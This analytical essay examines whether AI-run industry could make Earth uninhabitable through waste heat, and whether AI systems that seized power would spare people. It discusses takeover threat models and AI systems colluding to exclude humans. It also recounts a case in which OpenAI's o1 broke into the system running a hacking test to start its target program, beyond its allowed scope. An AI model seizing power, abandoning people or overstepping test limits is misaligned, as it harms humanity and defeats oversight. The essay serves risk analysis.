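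The two cases do differ here, because most of the harm from emissions falls on other people, often much later, whereas deaths by 2050 would include many of the decision-makers. Only a few governments would need to agree, too. But leaders would have to believe the warning while they could still act on it, and in Critch's story the damage becomes obvious only when it is too late. The commenter's argument also depends on AI systems that tell the truth, so it is little comfort to someone who doubts we can build them.

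### Faster ways to die

A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* raised a different objection, arguing that technology advanced enough to run the whole economy would also make attack much easier than defence. Someone would then probably kill everyone, by accident or on purpose, long before pollution or shortages could. Critch agreed that if everyone died within about a decade, a sudden loss of control was the likelier cause. His forecast of gradual extinction covers a longer period, up to 2050.

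This objection reduces the part of the danger from AI for which climate change could be a precedent, though not the danger overall, because we can learn very little about engineered diseases or automated weapons from the history of carbon emissions. For example, if there were a 60 percent chance that a fast catastrophe came first, the chance of extinction through slow damage to the planet could be at most 40 percent, even if such damage were otherwise certain to kill everyone.

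Governments might also guard against the fast routes and neglect the slow one; controls on dangerous biology, for example, would not save farmland. A second reader was more hopeful about a gradual decline, because people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most political and economic power. This reader thought the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both over the years available. Climate change suggests that agreement about a danger may not be enough, although no government has had to treat warming as a threat to the life of every citizen.

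### From possible to probable

Showing that a brake is missing shows that a disaster is possible. It does not show that one is likely, just as a lorry without brakes may never crash if the road is flat. For AI-driven industry to make the Earth uninhabitable and kill everyone, at least four things would have to be true:

- Industry becomes able to run and grow without people.
- People lose the ability to stop it.
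- It grows large enough, and does the right kind of damage, to make everywhere unlivable.
- Nobody in control, human or machine, keeps a place where people can survive.

If this were the only gradual route to extinction, each of the four conditions would need to be about 94 percent likely, on average, given that the earlier ones were met, for the overall chance to reach the 77 percent implied by Critch's figures. If each were 70 percent likely, the chance of all four would be 24 percent, and at 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. Critch also allows for war, so he does not need to be quite so confident about these four. But to apply his number to habitability alone, he would need very strong evidence for each of them, and the climate record can't provide it.

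The conditions are closely linked, as the layers of climate risk are, so multiplying their probabilities can also understate the danger. Anyone who gives a low probability therefore has to say which condition they expect to fail.

One reader called the 2021 post one of the most important ever written on the subject but doubted that its first two steps would happen so easily. Critch assumes that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. This friction might only delay automation, but a delay would give people more time to write rules while firms still needed humans.

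The condition about physical damage is the easiest of the four to investigate now, because a given amount of energy use adds the same heat to the planet no matter who owns the machines, whereas nobody can observe how an automated economy would treat people.

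## How much heat an AI-driven industry could add

An industry that did not burn fossil fuels would not be limited by their supply, but it would still warm the planet, because nearly all the energy machines use turns into heat. This waste heat is tiny today, but if energy use grew several hundredfold, it could match the worst warming that fossil fuels could cause. After a little over two more doublings of energy use, the planet would reach the limit beyond which the oceans evaporate.

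### Why energy use ends as heat

The energy that machines use ends up as heat. A data centre's chips don't move or build anything, so almost all the electricity it uses leaves as warm air or warm water. Other machines turn energy into heat more slowly. A train turns electricity into motion, which friction, air resistance and braking then turn into heat. A steelworks stores some energy in the metal, and that energy becomes heat as the steel rusts. Efficient machines need less energy for each task, but all the energy they use still becomes heat.

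Switching to clean energy cuts carbon dioxide emissions without necessarily cutting waste heat. A nuclear power station releases energy that would otherwise stay inside atoms, and turns about a third of it into electricity. The other two thirds warm the air or a nearby river straight away, and the electricity becomes heat when someone uses it. Fusion power, which would join light atoms as the Sun does, would also add new heat.

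Solar power adds much less, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a square metre of land receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, reflects 25 percent and absorbs the other 150 watts. A panel in the same place might reflect 10 percent and absorb 180 watts, of which 40 leave as electricity and become heat somewhere else. The panel therefore adds 30 watts of heat while supplying 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear power station would add about 120 watts of heat to supply the same electricity.

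### How much warming the heat would cause

The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long an Earth-like planet could support life if its inhabitants used ever more energy. They relied on the fact that a planet's temperature settles where the energy going out equals the energy coming in. Averaged over each square metre of the Earth's surface, the calculation goes like this:

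1. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight.
2. A surface at temperature T, measured in kelvins, emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is a physical constant. Greenhouse gases let only a fraction g of that energy escape to space. At today's temperature T₀, about 288 kelvins or 15°C, the balance is gσT₀⁴ = 240.
3. Waste heat of W watts adds to the energy that has to escape, so the new balance is gσT⁴ = 240 + W.
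4. Dividing the second balance by the first removes g and σ, and leaves (T / T₀)⁴ = 1 + W / 240.

The heat needed to reach a given temperature is therefore

W = 240 × [(T / T₀)⁴ − 1].

Warming Earth by 10°C, to an average surface temperature of 298 kelvins, would take about 35 watts of waste heat per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Energy use would have to grow about 875-fold to reach 35 watts.

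That formula probably overstates the heat required, because it keeps g fixed, which leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 3°C once such feedbacks have acted. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, 10°C of warming needs only about 13 watts per square metre, or 325 times today's energy use.

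The table shows how long steady growth would take to reach these levels. The last row is the gap of about 60 watts between the sunlight Earth absorbs and the most heat a steamy atmosphere can radiate.

| Outcome | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.14% | Years at 15% | Years if energy use doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
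| 10°C of warming, with feedbacks | 13 | 325 | 580 | 270 | 39 | 17 |
| 10°C of warming, fixed greenhouse effect | 35 | 875 | 680 | 317 | 45 | 20 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 60 | 1,500 | 730 | 342 | 49 | 21 |

World energy use grew by an average of 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024. Balbi and Lingam found that even growth of 1 percent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their result is consistent with the table.

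The rows are close together in time because each doubling adds as much heat as all the growth before it. Some people could probably survive 10°C of warming in cool highlands. A highland where the wet-bulb temperature now peaks at 23°C would reach the 35°C limit after about 16°C of warming, which would take roughly 21 watts of waste heat per square metre. An economy that had grown enough to warm the planet by 10°C would produce that much heat before it doubled again.

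Today's AI is nowhere near these levels. Colossus 2, which the research group Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, has an estimated 946 megawatts of computing power. Producing 13 watts per square metre across the whole Earth would take about 7 million data centres of that size, or one for every 21 square kilometres of land. An appendix to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) estimates that the world's data centres use about 50 gigawatts and would need to use 30,000 terawatts to produce the 60 watts per square metre in the last row. That is 600,000 times as much, which the appendix rounds up to a million.

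### Where the energy could come from

Few energy sources could support an industry this large. Robert Nachtrieb, a physicist, and Steven Smith, who works at the rocket company Blue Origin, list the world's fuels in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). If industry used energy fast enough to warm the planet by 10°C through waste heat alone, all the coal, oil and gas on their list would together last about three years, even including coal that people could probably never extract. The uranium would last about ten days in today's reactors.

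Their estimate for deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn, is more than 20 million times their total for all other fuels. That much deuterium would last about 75 million years at the same rate. Commercial fusion would therefore remove the limit on fuel, and reactors that got far more energy from uranium and thorium might too.

Land area limits how much solar power Earth can produce. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on how fast automated industry could grow, Damon Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times today's energy use. With the panels in the earlier example, the darker surface would add at most about 9 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet. The true figure would probably be lower, since Goldblatt and Watson estimate that turning all land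 into dark ocean would add about 5 watts. So the panels might cause 4 to 7°C of warming, which would be terrible but well short of a runaway greenhouse effect.

Nobody could farm under those panels, so a solar-powered industry would threaten people by taking their land long before its waste heat became dangerous. Dangerous heat would come mainly from nuclear energy, or from power collected in space and beamed to Earth.

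### How fast an automated economy might grow

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that economists mostly expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Some writers closer to AI development expect far faster growth. In a 2025 piece for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.

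In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the whole industrial system could copy itself if robots replaced the workers. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, at a competitive cost. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machinery aluminium smelters need. He combines these with other tables that show what equipment each industry owns.

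Binder estimates that an AI-driven economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. People today consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. He expects doubling to take closer to two years without fossil fuels, because solar panels and batteries need more capital.

Growth would be slower in the first few years because the economy would start with few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach 325 times today's level 12 to 19 years after the transition began. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different method and gets a similar timescale. He expects growth to reach its thermodynamic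 limit in less than 400 years on its present course, but about 26 years after someone invents a superintelligent AI.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a thin plastic film that would last one year, along with light cables and cheap iron batteries, and estimates that this system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Allowing for factories and transport, solar power could then double every ten days to a month. At one doubling a month, panels would cover all land within nine months.

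This limit applies to one sector after decades of engineering, and he accepts that robots and computer chips might hold growth back more. Even his slower figure, a doubling every year, is best read as an upper limit on how fast industry could grow. The person who shared Forethought's (2026) podcast interview with Binder similarly objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

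Robot manufacturing is still a small industry. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but total robot output takes about three years to double. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. Binder's forecast requires tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of full automation.

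### The claim that Earth could boil in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith have published a much more alarming date. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the time until it reaches some multiple of today's level is

t = k / r,

where k is the natural logarithm of that multiple. They calculate that k is about 10 for the Kelvin Limit, so growth of 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years.

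The growth rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Nachtrieb and Smith take 15 percent from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules a year. By their own figures, AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. If data centres alone grew by 15 percent a year from their present 50 gigawatts, they would take decades to match the rest of the world's energy use.

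The starting temperature also looks wrong. Nachtrieb and Smith do not state it, but k comes to 10.0 if the Earth starts at 255 kelvins (−18°C), roughly what its temperature would be without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 288 kelvins gives a k of 9.3. This mistake barely matters, because a logarithm changes little even when the number inside it halves.

| Assumptions | Years at 15% growth |
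|---|---|
| All energy use grows; surface goes from 255 kelvins to boiling (as published) | 67 |
| All energy use grows; surface goes from 288 kelvins to boiling | 62 |
| Only data centres grow at 15%; surface goes from 288 kelvins to boiling | 102 |
| All energy use grows; 10°C of warming, with feedbacks | 39 |
| Only data centres grow at 15%; 10°C of warming, with feedbacks | 79 |

The published figure of 67 years is too long in one respect, because it is the time until the Earth reaches 100°C. A blog post called *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people well before then, and concludes that 67 years is an upper bound. That would be right if all energy use grew by 15 percent a year. But the post mistakes the 633 exajoules for the energy used by data centres alone, so it misses the bigger problem with the estimate.

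Nachtrieb and Smith's formula also leaves out the runaway limit. It implies that a planet at 100°C radiates several hundred watts of waste heat per square metre, but the limit allows only about 60.

Any forecast of this kind assumes that growth continues for decades after it stops being plausible. UC San Diego's *Outer Limits* describes an earlier version by the physicist Tom Murphy, in which energy use grows at its historical rate and the Earth's surface becomes hot enough to boil water in just over 400 years. Murphy meant to show that such growth has to end, not to predict that it would continue. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation supports the same conclusion, but 15 percent growth in a small industry over five years is very little evidence of how the whole economy will grow over the next 67 years.

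### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give an even shorter deadline in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They warn that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and that uncontrolled growth in AI could cut this to four or five.

They assume that the planet is 0.3°C below the 1.5°C warming threshold and that warming it by that much takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it emits, which adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, warming the planet by 0.3°C would take 6.5 years.

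This surplus, which Zhu and Zhu call "un-emitted waste heat", is mostly solar energy trapped by greenhouse gases. All the energy people use in a year equals about 3 percent of it, and the energy data centres use equals less than 0.01 percent. Zhu and Zhu name carbon emissions as the main cause and describe heat from AI as a minor factor for now. The countdown is a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming will pass 1.5°C, and it would be almost the same without AI.

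For AI to shorten the countdown to between four and five years, its waste heat would have to average 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use, starting immediately. No power grid could supply that. Zhu and Zhu also describe an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem at 1.5°C, a threshold far too low for their conclusion. UNEP already considers that much warming inevitable, and it will do serious harm but will not make the Earth uninhabitable.

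The first paper in the series, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), is more careful about where heat comes from. It distinguishes nuclear and fossil energy, which add new heat, from solar and wind power, which mostly redirect energy already arriving from the Sun. It also argues that AI could save energy elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, though cheaper production might then lead people to consume more. But it gives no figure for how much heat the Earth can tolerate, so it cannot show how close the limit is.

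In the near term, AI harms the climate mainly through the emissions from generating its electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) cites a projection that electricity demand from AI data centres will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. If gas or coal supplies that electricity, the carbon dioxide will eventually trap far more heat than the machines give off.

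### Boiling the oceans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a more extreme outcome in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligent AI maximizing its energy and computing power might keep building power plants until their heat boiled the oceans. Human extinction would be a side effect, though one caused by a single AI.

Boiling the oceans away would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, about 6 million times the energy people use in a year. Fusing the deuterium in seawater could supply that energy about 4,000 times over.

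Boiling away the oceans would still take a long time at any scale discussed so far. Suppose industry gave off 120 watts per square metre, about 3,000 times today's waste heat, and the planet could get rid of half of it. The remaining 60 watts would take almost 600 years to bring the oceans to boiling point and nearly 4,000 years to evaporate them. To evaporate them in ten years, industry would have to use roughly 600,000 times as much energy as the world does now. That is about 19 doublings from today, compared with eight or nine for 10°C of warming.

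The air and surface water would heat up much sooner than the deep ocean, so people would die long before the seas boiled away. Doubts about whether an AI could ever boil the oceans therefore offer little reassurance, because much less heat would be enough to kill everyone.

Machines could tolerate more heat than people can. Computer chips often run at 60°C or more, so outdoor temperatures lethal to humans would make a data centre harder to cool but would not force it to close.

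### What could stop the growth first

Ordinary shortages would probably slow growth before waste heat became dangerous. In Binder's solar design, known reserves of iodine and caesium run out at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times today's energy use, and tin runs short near 1,000 terawatts. He does not expect these shortages to stop growth, because engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in his model, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. That seems right for common metals, but a shortage of one irreplaceable part, such as a precision gear, could delay a whole industry for years.

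The lack of commercial fusion is a more basic obstacle. Binder considers fusion speculative and expects fusion plants to be large and slow to build. This is partly why he bases his fastest estimates on solar power. If he is right, an industrial explosion would at first run on solar power, the energy source that adds the least heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith suggest several other limits. Electricity could become too expensive, developers could run out of human writing to train AI on, and companies might shift spending from training to running finished models, which takes less energy per task. These limits might slow the growth of data centres, but they would have less effect on robots building mines and steelworks.

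Better efficiency could postpone the problem. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Zhu and Zhu report that today's best circuits typically use 100,000 times as much. Even if engineers closed that gap, computing that doubled every year would use up the gain in 17 years. Heavy industry has far less room to improve. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

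In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth, with a focus on the waste heat limit*, Abbot and Malani (2025) modelled whether improvements in efficiency could keep up with economic growth. Depending on which plausible values they chose, waste heat either never limited the economy or did so within a few hundred years. Faster population growth could delay the limit, because more people would produce more inventions. It is unclear how this would apply to an economy in which AI systems did the inventing and used much of the energy.

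Governments could cap energy use or forbid fully automated factories, but Binder, like Critch, expects the industry to move to whichever country allows it. The trade penalties that Nordhaus proposed for climate agreements might not prevent this, since an automated economy that could make everything it needed would lose little if other countries refused to trade with it.

Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Cooling them is difficult because they can shed heat into a vacuum only by radiation. A flat panel at 60°C emits about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would need almost 0.7 square kilometres of panel, and more if sunlight fell on it. Zhu and Zhu call space the obvious long-term solution in their first paper, but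 in their second they deny that computing in low Earth orbit could grow enough to help. Rockets are too expensive to move most industry now, but they might be much more affordable in an economy hundreds of times larger than today's.

Balbi and Lingam mention two other options, stopping growth or shading the planet. Offsetting 13 watts of waste heat would require blocking about 5 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and offsetting 60 watts would require blocking a quarter. Shading on that scale would reduce the light that crops need, and the temperature would jump if the shade failed.

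Waste heat stops as soon as the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries after the fuel burns. If people noticed the warming and could still switch off the power plants, doing so would let the planet begin to cool, though the oceans would take much longer to release their stored heat.

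## Whether AI systems in control would leave people a habitable place

If people could no longer switch off the power plants that AI systems ran, human survival would depend on those systems. We can use physics to calculate how much heat would make the planet lethal, but not to predict whether the systems would stop before reaching that point. People in cool places have strong reasons to protect themselves from climate change, but machines that did not need a livable planet would preserve one only if they placed some value on human lives or had something to gain by keeping people alive.

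AI systems in control might preserve a living planet where people carried on much as before, ruin the planet but keep some people alive in shelters, or leave no survivors. Only the last outcome would be human extinction, so an AI-driven industry could make the whole Earth uninhabitable without causing extinction.

### What it would cost to spare people

Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates the price of a living planet in an essay from 2024. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for the Earth. Sunlight spreads out evenly, so at the Earth's distance d it covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

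πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive without a living planet would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the minimum for all of humanity at 800 gigawatts.

| What the AI would supply | Power (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output |
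|---|---|---|
| Normal sunlight for the whole Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| All the energy people use today | 20 | 5 parts in 100 trillion |
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 0.8 | 2 parts in 1,000 trillion |

Growing food under lamps wastes most of the energy, so real shelters would need many times the last figure. Even 100 times that figure would be less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

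The larger drawback for the AI is probably delay. An AI that wanted to keep the Earth livable would have to build more slowly here until it could move its industry into space. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), guessed that this would take more like a month than a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an estimate of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

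If an AI expected to spread through space for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares expects a completely indifferent AI to take the sunlight people need, and thinks it could even burn plants and animals for fuel. Christiano thinks complete indifference is possible but not the most likely cause of human deaths. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting nature and on honouring gods they doubt exist. An AI with similarly varied motives might spend a trillionth of a much larger economy on humans. He also thinks rapid industrial growth ruining the climate is a more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun.

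Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. Greenblatt breaks his own estimate into parts. By a takeover he means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that happens, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
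2. If they do, there is an 80 percent chance that a slight motive is enough. Together, these make about 70 percent.
3. The AI systems might also care about people a good deal, or have no wish to expand quickly. Allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent.

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25 percent when he includes violence during the takeover and deliberate killing afterwards. He expects about half of all people to die, averaged over the possible outcomes.

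His 15 percent is the closest thing to a published estimate of the chance that AI-driven industry would cause human extinction as a side effect, but it applies only if a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were 20 percent, for example, the chance of extinction by this route would be 3 percent. His definition of takeover also excludes power that AI systems acquire through honest trade with people, so the estimate leaves out part of Critch's story, where firms gain control largely by selling things.

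These estimates are uncertain. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In earlier comments under Soares's essay, he first implied about a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover, then lowered to 20 percent his estimate of the chance that more than 99 percent of people would die. The first step, the chance of even slight concern, matters most. Greenblatt puts it at 85 percent, but one commenter on his notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If his second step is unchanged, the commenter's figure lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

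### Why a small cost might still be too much

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth, but denies that this makes it likely to do so. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, taken from that fortune, would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he won't unless he has some reason to. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would be slightly better off if it didn't leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth.

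The analogy is meant only to rebut the view that an AI would leave the Earth alone, even if it cared nothing for humanity, because the solar system is so large. It doesn't show that an AI would care nothing for humanity, which is the claim Christiano and Greenblatt dispute.

An AI might also be content with a few power plants and never want the rest of the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI took one solar panel and left would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He points to a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test and started the program itself. This is fair evidence that training can produce persistence, but it falls far short of showing that an AI would want all the Sun's energy.

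People might hope to trade with AI systems for the sunlight they need. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the efficient country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law shows only that trade can be better than no trade, and a powerful AI could also take what it wanted. Suppose a field feeds a worker whose labour is worth $10 a day to an automated firm, while solar panels on the same field would earn the firm $100 a day. The firm would gain more by taking the field if nobody could stop it.

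*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes using law to give people and AI systems reasons to trade. It argues that when their goals conflict, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let AI systems profit from many small deals over time, and they would lose those profits by attacking. This seems most promising while people still have something to sell and courts can enforce contracts. It offers much less protection once industry can run without people or courts.

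Greenblatt also considers that an AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would pay for this, or because it suspects that it is in a simulation designed to test how it treats people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but many people would regard that as death. We have no evidence about what aliens would pay for, so these possibilities are a weak basis for a confident estimate in either direction.

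Even an AI that did care about people might care in the wrong way. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that people liked wolves enough to keep them around but bred them into dogs. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an AI might alter people to suit its other tastes, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. Some of these outcomes would be terrible without being extinction, and a few altered humans in an enclosure would be a much worse future than most people want.

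An AI that cares about people might give up a fixed amount of wealth to spare them, or a fixed share of whatever it has. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's figure imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars, and the commenter expected such an AI to delay its expansion to save the people. But if the AI could eventually reach 10 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of those stars, or about 8 billion, so by its own scoring it should refuse to wait that long. Greenblatt's argument works only if the AI would give up a small share of its wealth however rich it became.

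People seem to have some concern of both kinds, but their record with other species is mixed. They spend a great deal on conservation and still keep horses that they no longer need for transport. They also wiped out the dodo, though saving it would have cost the Dutch trading empire almost nothing. Greenblatt acknowledges the problem that organisations rarely pursue small, inexpensive goals unrelated to the rest of their work. Human behaviour is a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that an AI would spare nobody, but it hardly supports a figure as high as 85 percent.

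Soares also argues that an AI would have reason to kill survivors because people who had built one superintelligent AI might build a rival. Christiano thinks an advanced AI could guard against this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems right for an AI with secure control of the planet, but one that had only just won power, or might still lose it, would have more to fear from survivors.

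### One system or many

A single AI in control could decide to spare the Earth. If several were competing, any one that delayed could lose a great deal to its rivals, even if the delay meant almost no loss for the group as a whole. Suppose two AI systems own equal amounts of industry, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth while the other keeps building. If industry doubles every year, the one that pauses ends up with 48.6 percent of the total instead of half. If industry doubles every month, which Binder thinks solar power might eventually do, its share falls to a third.

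The same incentive makes countries reluctant to cut emissions, except that an AI might suffer none of the damage itself. Christiano doubted that ordinary competition would force firms to abandon people, but he considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because a few days' lead could decide a war. Greenblatt also lists an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases in which slight concern for people would not be enough.

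However, AI systems might be better than governments at keeping promises. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the book's supplement, suggests that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to act for them all. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a more complete solution, in which AI systems combine their goals and become a single agent. That agent would have no rivals left that might cheat on an agreement or withdraw from it, as a country might leave a climate treaty after an election. Even without a merger, a few systems could monitor a limit on energy use fairly easily, because power plants large enough to overheat a planet would be hard to hide.

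The same abilities could let AI systems leave people out of their agreements. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AI systems would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. AI systems that can merge or read each other's minds may not need those laws. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could rob people without looking untrustworthy to other AI systems, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't look like a thief to his neighbours. People couldn't join the agreement because they couldn't tell an honest design for a shared AI from a fraudulent one.

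Better coordination would protect people only if at least one of the parties wanted to protect them. Suppose ten AI systems control the solar system, each with an independent 50 percent chance of caring enough to use the resources needed for the Earth's survival.

- With no way to enforce an agreement, one system that doesn't care can ruin the planet. All ten would have to care, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000.
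- With reliable agreements, one system that cares can pay the others to leave the Earth alone. If it owns a tenth of the Sun's output, normal sunlight for the Earth costs it less than a two-hundred-millionth of its income. The chance that at least one of the ten cares is about 999 in 1,000.

An AI in sole control would have a 50 percent chance of caring about people, so competition could make people much safer or much less safe, depending on whether promises are kept. The real difference would be smaller than these figures suggest. Companies train AI systems in similar ways, so if one didn't care about people, the others probably wouldn't either. A ruthless system could also threaten the Earth to demand larger concessions from one that cared.

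*The Polarity Problem* argues that outcomes with several AI powers are likely to be safer for humanity than outcomes with one. Kraus (2025) gives a possible reason in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By the time a superintelligent AI exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, and some might help people stop it from taking over. Their values would only need to be good enough to keep them from all conspiring together. This is a good reason to prefer many systems while people still hold power, but it is less reassuring once people have lost it.

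Any agreement to protect the Earth would also have to last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) optimistically assumes that the first powerful AI systems are fairly kind, nobody seizes sole control, and the Earth is a protected zone, but still predicts that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and those that take more resources can make more copies. Once they have used up the spare material in the solar system, they have more reason to use the Earth, and the remaining systems may be descended from those least inclined to leave it alone.

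The essay concedes that AI systems could foresee this and agree to prevent it, if those who cared were still strong enough to enforce the rules. They might have little time, since AI systems could go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of thought and change in a single year. The prediction also assumes that restraint puts AI systems at enough of a disadvantage for competition to eliminate it. That is plausible if restraint means giving up a planet's worth of land, minerals and sunlight, but shelters for a few thousand people would use so little that AI systems with even a faint remaining concern for people might preserve them after the oceans had gone.
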